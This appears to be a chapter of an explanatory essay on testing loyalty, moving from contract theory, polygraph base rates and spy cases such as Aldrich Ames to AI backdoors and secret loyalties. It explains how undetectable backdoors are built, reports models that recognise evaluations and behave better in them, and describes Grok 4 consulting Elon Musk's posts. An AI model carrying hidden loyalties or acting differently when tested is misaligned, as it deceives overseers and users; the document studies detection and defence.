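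Drawing the trials at random from real orders would catch a common condition but probably not a rare one. If one order in 10,000 comes from a patient in hospital, 300 random trials have about a 97% chance of including none. It is reasonable to expect little harm from a fault this rare if it is accidental, but not if it is treachery, because someone may be able to bring the condition about on purpose.

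*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan-approval program from a dishonest supplier. The bank tests the program on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the supplier has built in a hidden way to guarantee approval, perhaps through a small change to the last digits of the loan amount, and sells the secret to applicants. A random sample of honest applications would almost never contain such a change, but the bank's branches would receive it from applicants who had bought the secret.

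### Hidden action

Economists call a related problem hidden action. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers a principal who sees the result of an agent's work but not the work itself. The result *x(a, θ)* depends on the agent's effort *a* and on luck *θ*. A short tablet count, for example, could come from theft, a dropped bottle, or a bad night when the patient took extra.

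The agent dislikes effort, so he would rather shirk. The principal can encourage effort by tying pay to results, but then bad luck can also lower the agent's pay. Under Holmstrom's assumptions, this compromise is always worse than what the two could agree on if the principal saw the effort directly. The best contract sets bonuses and penalties according to *fₐ/f*, where *f* is the probability of the result given the agent's effort and *fₐ* is how fast that probability changes as effort increases. This is likelihood reasoning again, because a result should affect pay strongly when effort makes a large difference to how probable it is.

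Holmstrom also derives when an additional signal *y* is worth having. It is worthless exactly when

*f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)*

A signal has no value if it adds no information about effort once the principal knows the result. Any other signal has some value if it is free, however noisy it is. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman looks after some parts of a machine but not others. Finding out which part failed lets the owner avoid penalising him for breakdowns he could not have prevented. The patient's family might install a dispenser that logs each opening, to help them distinguish tablets the patient took at night from tablets the carer took home.

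Monitoring costs money, so Holmstrom also considers checking only after bad results, or checking at random. Checking after bad results is useless against a carer who is waiting, because her results are good. Random checks are more promising. Holmstrom notes that even a very low chance of a check will keep the agent honest if the check reveals exactly what the agent did and the penalty is heavy enough.

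However, this theory mostly addresses a different question from the family's. Holmstrom's principal already knows that the agent is self-interested and designs the contract accordingly. Holmstrom admits in a footnote that such a principal doesn't strictly need to infer anything from the result, since he can work out what a rational agent will do. *Moral Hazard* (1999) separates hidden action from adverse selection, in which the agent's type is hidden before the parties sign a contract. Loyalty is part of the agent's type. A good contract can make a disloyal carer behave honestly, which may be all the family needs, but while the contract works, her conduct won't show whether she is loyal.

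### Signs that mimics cannot afford

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta addressed hidden types in *Trust in Signs*. As Chandrasekharan (2002) explains their account, the qualities that make people trustworthy are invisible, so others look for visible signs of them. Dishonest people know this and imitate the signs, so others must also judge whether the signs are genuine. A sign is informative if trustworthy people can readily give it and mimics can't. Smiling fails this test because a wicked uncle can smile as easily as a kind one.

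Gambetta and Przepiorka later tested part of this idea in the laboratory. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (2014), they had 215 Oxford students divide £8 with a stranger, either keeping £7 and giving £1 or keeping £4.50 and giving £3.50. In a second game, another student could entrust money to them. Those who were trusted could then keep £6 and return £5, or keep £10 and leave the other student with £1.

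80% of the students who had been generous in the first game returned the money in the second, compared with 28% of those who had been mean. These figures imply that generosity was about six times as common among the students who returned the money as among those who kept it, which is quite a good likelihood ratio for one small gift.

The gift cost only £2.50, and a cheat stood to gain more than that from being trusted. The gift was still informative, probably because most of the students didn't know that a second game was coming and so had no reason to fake generosity. In the one group that did know, 11% gave generously and then pocketed the money, compared with 3% of the others. Generosity also predicted honesty less well in that group, but this difference was not statistically significant. So the experiment is evidence that some people fake generosity when they can profit from it, but not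 that faking made generosity useless as a sign of honesty. People would presumably try harder to fake it if they stood to gain more than a few pounds.

Mimicry was much more common when it was free. Among students who could say whatever they liked about their earlier choice, 60% of those who had been mean claimed to have been generous, and 18 of these 23 liars went on to keep the money.

### Signs from a trained agent

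Bacharach and Gambetta's account requires that how hard a sign is to display depends on the hidden quality. This is often true of people. A carer who dislikes her patient, for example, will find ten years of kindness exhausting. The account works less well for an AI agent that a developer can train to display any sign. Training an agent to be kind takes about as much work whether or not the developer has also given it a secret loyalty, and every copy can then be kind with almost no extra work.

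The same goes for signs that look like sacrifices. If pharmacists start trusting agents that turn down commissions, a dishonest developer can train its agent to refuse every commission below some large sum. Signs of ability are more reliable. *Cooperating to show that you care* points out that most models of signalling concern ability, as when a good fighter can risk picking fights because he is less likely to get hurt. An agent that solves a new and difficult problem demonstrates its ability to do so, but gives no evidence of whose interests it will serve.

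Chandrasekharan says that Bacharach and Gambetta think people can often avoid being fooled by mimicry if they check identity. An employer who knows that a carer is the same person who proved honest last year doesn't have to judge all her signs again. This is more complicated with AI agents, because a developer can update a model and keep its name, and someone else can take a well-behaved copy and retrain it. But when two copies are identical, good conduct by one is evidence about the other. A million users' experience can then count as one very long record, although it still won't cover conditions that none of them encountered.

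Punishment can also make a sign of loyalty riskier to fake. Chandrasekharan observes that threats of prison or ostracism work because of how those punishments feel, so they won't deter a robot. They may still deter the company that made it, so the most useful signs probably come from the company. It could let outsiders examine its training data, or promise to forfeit a large sum if anyone finds a hidden aim in the robot. Either offer would be riskier for a company with something to hide. Such offers are much weaker evidence against a loyalty that an employee planted without the company's knowledge.

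### Staged temptations

If a disloyal agent is behaving well only because it hasn't had the right opportunity, an examiner can try to create one. For example, the family might leave out a box of tablets that isn't on any list. If a loyal carer would never take the box and a disloyal one would take it 60% of the time, leaving it alone gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, in favour of loyalty. An ordinary clean month gives only about 1.1, even against the impatient thief.

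The bait has to be something the disloyal agent wants. A carer who secretly works for a relative hoping to change the patient's will has no use for stolen tablets, and a thief waiting for the jewellery may ignore them too. The agent also has to believe that the opportunity is real. Let *t* be the chance that a disloyal agent takes the bait when it suspects nothing, and let *r* be the share of traps it recognises and therefore avoids. The ratio from one pass is then

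*LR = 1 / (1 − t(1 − r))*

For *t* = 0.6, the ratio falls quickly as recognition improves:

| Share of traps recognised | Ratio after one pass | Ratio after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | about 9,500 |
| 50% | 1.4 | about 35 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the traps are independent. This is optimistic, because an agent that sees through one trap is likely to see through similar ones. Staged scenes also tend to be a little too convenient. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reviews research which found that language models often recognise tests and behave better in them.

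*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the bottom row of the table as a theorem. If a model can adjust its behaviour to signs of an evaluation, tests of its outputs alone cannot distinguish it from a model that behaves well everywhere. The paper supports this with a version of the language model Llama-3 that follows one policy when it detects markers of an evaluation and another when it doesn't. This proves that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training often produces one. The paper suggests letting examiners observe the model's internal state as well.

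Traps also work as a deterrent when the agent can't tell them from real opportunities. Suppose a stolen box is worth $200 to the carer, losing her job would cost her $5,000, and real thefts go undiscovered. If more than about 4% of apparent opportunities are traps, a purely selfish carer does better by leaving every box alone. The patient is then safe, but a disloyal carer passes the test as easily as a loyal one. A family should therefore tell the carer that it sets traps if it wants to prevent theft, but not if it wants to learn about her character.

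### Backdoors that no examiner can find

An examiner can copy an AI agent and look inside it, which she can't do with a carer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such an examination has limits too. Their theorems concern classifiers, programs that give a yes or no answer, like the bank's loan program. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse the program's answer by slightly changing the input.

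A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored program from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient, roughly, if its running time stays manageable as the program gets larger. How hard a backdoor is to detect depends on what the examiner is allowed to see.

| | She can only run the program | She can also read its weights |
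|---|---|---|
| Programs covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network built on random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
| What the supplier changes | Adds a hidden signature check | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Can someone who sees the trick reuse it? | No | Yes |

If the examiner can only run the program, the supplier can hide a backdoor using digital signatures, the same tool that would let a pharmacy check a carer's orders. The supplier adds a check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs contain no valid signature, so the classifier answers normally. When someone with the signing key supplies a valid one, the check reverses the answer. To find such an input without the key, the examiner would have to forge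 a signature.

This requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. An examiner who could read the code might well notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise it, but she still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

The construction for an examiner who can read everything is subtler. It uses random Fourier features, a method in which the network computes

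*answer = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )*

Here *x* is the input, the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest supplier trains the network correctly but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term, and therefore the answer.

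The examiner could notice something wrong only by distinguishing the supplier's numbers from truly random ones. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as some lattice problems that cryptographers use to build codes meant to withstand quantum computers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes this hardness as conjectured. If the conjecture is right, the examiner cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor, even by inspecting the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

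### How far the theorem reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their proof for the case where an examiner can read the weights covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random features. Developers normally train larger networks by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive such training, but they prove that the signature-based kind can. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) examines the same question for language models and for networks that someone has deliberately made unreadable.

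The theorem also concerns what a skilled and dishonest supplier could do, and does not estimate how many suppliers do it. There is no obvious reason a disloyal tendency that arose by accident in training would be cryptographically protected.

These backdoors also need someone to deliver the trigger. A prescription agent with one would serve the patient faithfully until a person with the key sent it a doctored message. A secret loyalty that affects everyday choices, such as which pharmacy to use, has to show up on everyday inputs, so tests are more likely to find it. So although the theorem means an examiner can't be guaranteed to find every backdoor, it still makes sense to search for the less sophisticated ones.

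### Defences that work without detection

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training procedure. The client would also have to make sure that the random numbers used in training were really random. This works if the supplier is only renting out computers, but it is harder if the client is paying for expertise and doesn't know what the procedure should be.

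They also suggest running the program on several slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers. If the random alterations are much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the trigger has little effect on the average. But larger alterations also make ordinary answers less accurate, and a supplier who knows their size can design a bigger trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) develops the theory of a different approach, detecting the trigger when it arrives.

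*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) starts from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around at some maximum, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and computes

*P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )*

The inner calls should give *x + u* and *y − u*, which add up to *x + y*. Because *u* is random, nobody can choose an *x* and *y* that reliably hit a fault. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so a whole run fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the run with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know where the faults are.

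The paper discusses whether a similar trick could protect machine-learning models that are accurate on average but may have a backdoor. The trick needs a task that can be broken into random pieces and put back together. Addition is such a task, but it is hard to see how ordering a painkiller or choosing a pharmacy could be.

The most encouraging recent result concerns attackers who can only poison the training data, by adding examples that teach the model to misbehave in response to a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such attackers can't have the protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The attacker's training procedure uses inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers to produce a model that can tell them apart. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the attacker's rule for which inputs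 are triggers. If that rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own model won't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. No version of the attack worked while staying hidden from the defender.

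The result doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. The defender also needs access to the model's weights and a supply of labelled triggers. Kaneko expects these triggers to come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident. This makes the method most promising after a first betrayal. A pharmacy chain that had caught enough padded orders might work out the rule behind them and protect every other patient who uses the same agent. If the agent had only behaved well, the chain would have no triggers to learn from.

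## How well can the loyalty of a human be tested?

An examiner can question a human carer and look into her past, her bank account and her private life, but can't run her through 300 trial orders in an afternoon, or copy her and look inside. Governments run all these checks on the people they trust with secrets. Some of those people turned out to be spies, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how well the checks work.

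### Telling lies from truths

The simplest test is to ask the carer whether she is stealing tablets and watch her as she answers. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people with no special training or equipment judged whether 4,435 others were lying. In a typical study, they judged statements by strangers that lasted about 52 seconds, and usually half of the statements were lies. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

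They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so they mistook 39% of truths for lies. A verdict of "lying" is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when the speaker is lying as when she is honest. If the family thinks there is a 5% chance that the carer is stealing, deciding that she looks shifty should raise their estimate to about 6%.

Psychologists have two main explanations for this poor performance. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) discusses the first, that people look for the wrong signs. For example, Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact. The second is that there is very little to detect. *Deceptively simple* describes an analysis of 158 possible cues, in which even the cues that predicted lying, such as vocal pitch, were too weak to be of much use. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* finds no scientific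 support for the popular courses that teach people to spot lies from tiny facial movements. The second explanation is more discouraging because training could correct a false belief about eye contact, but that would help little if liars show no reliable signs.

Nervousness can make honest people look dishonest. Viewers of silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% of those who did. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people with a lot at stake look like the popular image of a tormented liar, whether or not they are lying. An honest carer who is afraid of losing her job might well look guilty.

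People judged honesty slightly more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see her, and when they had some earlier exposure to her (56% instead of 52%). Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* gives averages of 54.5% for groups such as police officers and judges and 53.3% for novices. There is also little sign that a few people are especially good at this. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a follow-up analysis in which the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than the best scores guessing would have produced among so many people.

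Whether a lie is detected depends more on the speaker than on the judge. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* found that judges distinguished lies from truth with an average accuracy of 55.7% and did not reliably differ in skill, but some speakers were consistently easier to read than others, and some consistently seemed more honest. How honest a person seems therefore depends partly on their face and voice.

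### Challenges to the 54% figure

Some researchers think that people detect lies better when they rate honesty on a scale or judge unconsciously. But Bond and DePaulo found that people told lies from truths slightly less well with rating scales than with yes-or-no verdicts. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* argues that comparisons of indirect and direct methods often confuse beating chance with beating direct judgement. The 54% average for ordinary judgement is itself well beyond what chance would explain, so beating chance doesn't show that an indirect method is better.

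*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data and questions what can be concluded from experiments in which half of the statements are lies. Lies are much rarer in most settings, and people tend to believe what they hear. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie, judges with the same habits would be right about 61% of the time. They would still miss more than half of the lies, so their higher accuracy would not make them better at finding a traitor.

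A test of loyalty also has to predict what someone will do. The family wants to know whether the carer will steal next winter, but most experiments concern what somebody has already done, seen or felt. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* found no meta-analysis of how well people detect false intentions. In one of its experiments, observers did worse than chance. Two earlier studies had reported accuracy of 70% or more, but one used only two observers.

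### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In a common format, the examiner mixes questions about espionage with comparison questions that would make almost anyone uneasy. The machine measures only arousal. The examiner infers deception if the person reacts more strongly to the questions about espionage.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the most thorough review of the evidence, found little basis for expecting polygraph tests to be extremely accurate, because honest people also react physically to the fear of being disbelieved. They may also react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others already think them guilty.

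The Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically a mock crime that some participants had committed and others hadn't. It concluded that such tests can distinguish lies from truths "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least for examinees who haven't been trained to beat them. It added that the studies almost certainly overestimate accuracy outside the laboratory. People in a mock crime have little to lose, and in real cases the examiner often knows the other evidence.

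Screening is harder than investigating an incident. An investigator can ask a specific question with a clear answer, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" A screening question has to be more general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Someone who once mentioned a project's name to his wife may not know the honest answer. The Council found no clear agreement in any agency on how to judge such answers, and thought screening was almost certainly less accurate than testing in specific cases.

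It also took deliberate cheating seriously. People can use mental or physical effort to alter everything the polygraph measures, and some liars have escaped detection this way in laboratory tests. A spy backed by a foreign intelligence service has a motive to learn how to do this and can get help. It is less clear whether he could fool an examiner who was looking for signs of cheating.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

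Even a much better polygraph would work poorly for screening because spies are so rare. The Council imagines a workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies. It assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered higher than the research justified. At that level, a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten.

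The agency must still decide how suspicious a score has to be before someone fails. The table gives the Council's results for a sensitive setting, designed to catch most spies, and a strict one, designed to spare loyal employees. The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from the Council's figures.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
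| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The general formula comes from counting the people who fail. Let *N* be the number of people tested and *b* the base rate of disloyalty. Let *s* be the share of disloyal people who fail the test, and *f* the share of loyal people who fail it, which is the false positive rate. The test then produces *N·b·s* disloyal failures and *N·(1 − b)·f* loyal ones. Dividing the disloyal failures by all failures gives

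*P(disloyal | fails) = b·s / ( b·s + (1 − b)·f )*

*N* cancels out, so the size of the workforce doesn't matter. At the sensitive setting, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, so the formula gives about one in 200. At the strict setting, *s* is 0.2 and *f* is about 0.004, so it gives about one in 20.

The likelihood ratio for failing, *s/f*, is about 5 at the sensitive setting and 51 at the strict one. Either would be useful evidence in many other situations, but here the odds before the test are 999 to 1 in favour of loyalty. If the test catches eight of the ten spies, it must flag no more than eight of the 9,990 loyal employees for at least half of those who fail to be spies.

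Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a test. At the strict setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight out of ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9% of employees.

The same polygraph could be much more informative in an investigation. Suppose someone has leaked a file that only 30 people had seen. If the error rates stayed the same, an employee who failed at the sensitive setting would be about 15% likely to be the culprit, and one who failed at the strict setting about 64%. The error rates would probably change, because people who know they are suspects have good reason to be nervous. But narrowing the list of suspects makes the result more informative than any likely improvement in the machine would.

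### Why agencies keep using it

The Council called the choice between these two kinds of error unacceptable for screening staff at the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories work on nuclear weapons. It said the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Agencies kept using it, and counterintelligence officials who met the committee behind the review considered it the most valuable method of finding spies when direct evidence is lacking.

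The best arguments for keeping the polygraph are that it deters people and prompts admissions. An employee who expects a test may decide not to copy a file, and a dishonest applicant may not apply. During the test, people sometimes admit things that the agency would never have discovered otherwise. The Council thought that the polygraph probably has some value for both purposes, but pointed out that this value depends on what people believe about the machine, whether or not the belief is true. A fake machine might work nearly as well if employees believed in it enough.

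The admissions that polygraph tests prompt are a stronger argument for testing than deterrence is, because an investigator can check an admission without relying on the polygraph's accuracy. But admissions come from people who are willing to make them, and may have little to do with spying. Deterrence doesn't reveal who is disloyal, and it probably works least well on a spy whose handlers have told him how unreliable the test is.

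Managers may also come to believe in the polygraph themselves, and the Council warned that too much confidence in it could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. It recommended that any agency using the test treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors who screen for rare diseases also investigate positive results further, but they normally have a more accurate follow-up test. The Council found no such test for polygraph failures, and none of the alternatives, including measurements of brain activity, had outperformed the polygraph.

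The Department of Energy kept the polygraph but reduced the programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This spares many loyal employees the test. By the formula above, it makes a failed test stronger evidence of spying only if spies are more common in the most sensitive jobs. Spies may be more common there, since foreign intelligence services would most like to recruit people in those jobs, but nobody knows by how much.

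### Vetting and the search for warning signs

Background vetting relies on a person's record instead of her reactions. Investigators check police and credit files and talk to people who know her, and traditionally they repeat this every few years. The US government has been moving to continuous vetting, in which computers constantly check such records, so officials learn of an arrest or a bankruptcy within days. Employers can also monitor what staff do on their computers. In one project, researchers scored archived emails for anger and other signs of risk.

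Vetting works only if something in a person's life predicts betrayal. The best-known evidence comes from a US defence research centre that has collected espionage cases for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, based mostly on press reports, books and court records.

Money was the most common motive, but it has become less dominant. It was a motive for 45% of those who began in the 1980s and 28% of those who began after 1989. Divided loyalties came second in the later group, at 22%, and more than two-thirds of that group received no payment at all. Herbig also looked at what was happening in people's lives around the time they began:

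| Reported circumstance | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 33% |
| Unexplained wealth while spying | 21% |
| Marital problems | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 9% |
| Immediate financial crisis as the trigger | 8% |
| Marked change in behaviour before spying only | 3% |

Herbig describes a common pattern in which a problem builds over months until some small event prompts the person to act. For example, someone going through an expensive divorce has thought about selling secrets but resisted. Then another lawyer's bill arrives, and he contacts an embassy.

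This account is plausible for many of the cases, but it has limited use for prediction. The database has no comparison group of loyal employees, who also get divorced and fall behind on loans. If 10% of loyal employees have trouble with debt, investigating everyone in the Council's workforce who does would mean looking at about 999 loyal employees to find three of the ten spies. Some lists of stressful events that Herbig reviews also include marriages, births and promotions, which would eventually put most of the workforce under suspicion.

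The database also leaves out spies who were never caught, and Herbig says there are undoubtedly more cases that have never come to light. A spy who pays off his debts and buys a new car is easier to catch than one who lives modestly and spies out of conviction, so money troubles are likely to be more common among known spies than among all spies. Hindsight may distort the findings further, because reporters look for debts and drinking after a spy is arrested but don't look for them in the lives of loyal colleagues.

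Suspicious acts are probably better evidence than personal troubles. Few loyal employees keep trying to open files they have no need to see. Herbig describes a Carnegie Mellon University comparison of spies and computer saboteurs, which found that worrying behaviour was often visible beforehand and that employers had in many cases ignored or failed to notice broken rules. But colleagues very rarely report one another. In a 1994 opinion poll, about half of the respondents said they would first try to talk a colleague out of breaking the rules. People in later focus groups said they would report a colleague if the threat was serious and clearly related to security, but this is seldom obvious at the time.

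### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and spied for Moscow for the last nine. His betrayals led to the deaths of at least ten intelligence sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*. He had gone through most of the checks that agencies use. The entries before 1985 come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994).

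| Year | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Polygraph on joining | Passed, after admitting that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a delivery bicycle |
| 1962 | Background investigation | Nothing bad in police or credit records |
| About 1967 | Psychological assessment | A loner, poorly suited to recruiting agents |
| 1983 | Routine reinvestigation | A social drinker with no serious alcohol problem |
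| 1985 | Ames begins spying | |
| 1986 | Polygraph | Passed |
| 1991 | Polygraph | Passed |

The early checks may have been right about Ames's loyalty, since as far as anyone knows he was not a spy in 1962 or 1983. But the 1983 investigator missed other problems, and found only that Ames became "a bit enthusiastic" when he drank too much. In Mexico City, Ames had been so drunk after a traffic accident that he couldn't answer the police. He had also left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train, and he hadn't reported his relationship with a Colombian diplomat whom he later married. Supervisors knew about some of these problems, but the information didn't always reach the people who decided on his next job. In 1983 he took charge of the branch responsible for counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet operations.

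The two later polygraphs are harder to excuse. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Ames passed despite responses that appeared deceptive. Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames ignored, report says* described a draft report by the CIA's inspector general that found indications he had lied on key questions about money. One could conclude that the polygraph worked and the examiners failed, but the base-rate calculation suggests why examiners might dismiss signs of deception. If nearly everyone who looks deceptive turns out to be loyal, an examiner gets used to finding innocent explanations for suspicious charts.

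Ames also lived beyond his salary, a familiar warning sign. He earned less than $70,000 a year but bought a $540,000 house with cash and drove a new Jaguar. He said that his wife's family in Colombia was rich. Nobody at the CIA checked this for some time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*.

The harm Ames caused eventually exposed him. The CIA lost nearly all of its active agents in the Soviet Union soon after he began selling their names, so it had reason to suspect that someone had betrayed them. In 1991 the CIA and FBI began a joint investigation. Ames topped a list of 29 employees under scrutiny, but the investigators didn't ask for financial records for ten months. Once they looked closely, they found more than a million dollars that his salary couldn't explain. In 1993, as WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024) recounts, agents searched his rubbish,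 tapped his telephone and followed his car from a light aircraft. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

Better financial checks would probably have caught Ames years earlier. They would have been much less useful against Ana Montes, who analysed Cuba for the US Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for the Cuban government until her arrest in 2001. She disagreed with American policy in Latin America and took almost no money. She passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported his suspicions about her in 1996, but an investigator interviewed her and no case followed. The case against her began years later, when investigators matched her to clues about an unidentified Cuban agent.

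In both cases, investigators first learned that there was a spy and then worked out who it was. This is much easier than screening, because the list of suspects is short and investigators can compare known events with each person's movements and bank account. The checks that worked best therefore began only after the damage was done.

### Lying and disloyalty

A perfect lie detector would show whether a person believed her own answers, and it would have caught Ames in 1986 and Montes in 1994. It would also flag a loyal employee who was hiding an affair, unless the examiner kept the questions very narrow.

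A lie detector would not have caught Ames in 1962, when he had not yet betrayed anyone. Asking him about the future probably wouldn't have helped much either, because most people have only a rough idea of what they would do under severe temptation, and a lie detector can't reveal what the person doesn't know.

Honest answers can also be wrong about the past. The Council noted that people taking a screening test may believe they are lying when their answers are factually true, or the reverse. A foreign service could exploit this. Suppose a stranger shows an engineer a convincing badge from the engineer's own government, asks for copies of certain designs to help investigate a leak, and says that nobody else must know. The engineer supplies them for years. When asked whether he has ever given secrets to an unauthorised person, he says no and believes it. He would pass a perfect lie detector,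 he has no debts or grievances, and he thinks he is doing his duty. The examiner would have to find out whom the stranger worked for to discover that anything was wrong.

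## How well can the loyalty of an AI be tested?

An examiner can ask an AI agent the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, write the opening words of its answers, read its training data, and record the calculations behind each reply. To measure how much these advantages help, researchers have given models secret loyalties and other hidden aims, then counted how often an audit, meaning an examination for hidden aims, finds them.

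### How a loyalty differs from a backdoor

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton et al., 2026) argues that researchers should prioritize defending against secret loyalties. A model might secretly serve a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The paper calls this actor the principal, but "beneficiary" is clearer here because the patient is the agent's official principal.

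In an ordinary backdoor, such as the one in the dishonest supplier's loan program, the attacker chooses the trigger and the program's response in advance. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker who plants a full loyalty specifies only a goal. The model then has to work out who the beneficiary is, what would help them, whether now is a good time to act and how likely it is to be caught.

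There are many cases in between, so Kwon and colleagues place models on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. One is how widely the loyalty activates, and the other is how freely the model chooses its actions. For a prescription agent that secretly serves a drug seller, the extremes might look like this:

| | Takes one fixed action | Chooses its own actions |
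|---|---|---|
| Activates on a narrow signal | Doubles the dose when a message contains a code word | Looks for ways to help the seller once it has seen the code word |
| Activates whenever it might help | Adds a box to every order it can | Considers in every conversation whether and how it could help the seller |

An agent's position on these scales affects which tests can work. Neural Cleanse, a method of finding backdoors, searches for an unusually small change to the input that reliably changes the output. An agent in the bottom right corner has no such fixed link. But it has to keep weighing opportunities, including those it decides against, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that this weighing may leave traces inside the model even when the agent does nothing wrong.

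Probably no one has yet built a model that would scheme for an attacker across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in *AI Integrity* that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to do this, though they thought this might soon change. They considered a general political slant the easiest kind of tampering to detect, because standard evaluations can measure it.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

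Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Before replying, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject.

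Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt, but wrote that it happened "sometimes", which is a weaker claim than "systematically". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also looked up Musk's opinions when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, produced a longer answer that drew on a wider range of sources.

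Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, told it to look for sources representing all sides, but didn't tell it to consult Musk. In a statement Willison quotes, xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

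Whether this was a secret loyalty depends on the definition. The definition in Kwon and colleagues' abstract doesn't require anyone to have intended the loyalty, but the one in Forethought's summary of the paper does. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended it. Looking up a man's opinions also falls short of advancing his interests.

The case shows that a widely used model can give one person's views special weight without disclosing this to its users, and that reading its instructions may not reveal it. It is much weaker evidence about whether auditors could find a concealed loyalty, because Grok displayed its searches and users only had to read them. A model with any skill at concealment would probably not have searched for Musk's name where users could see it.

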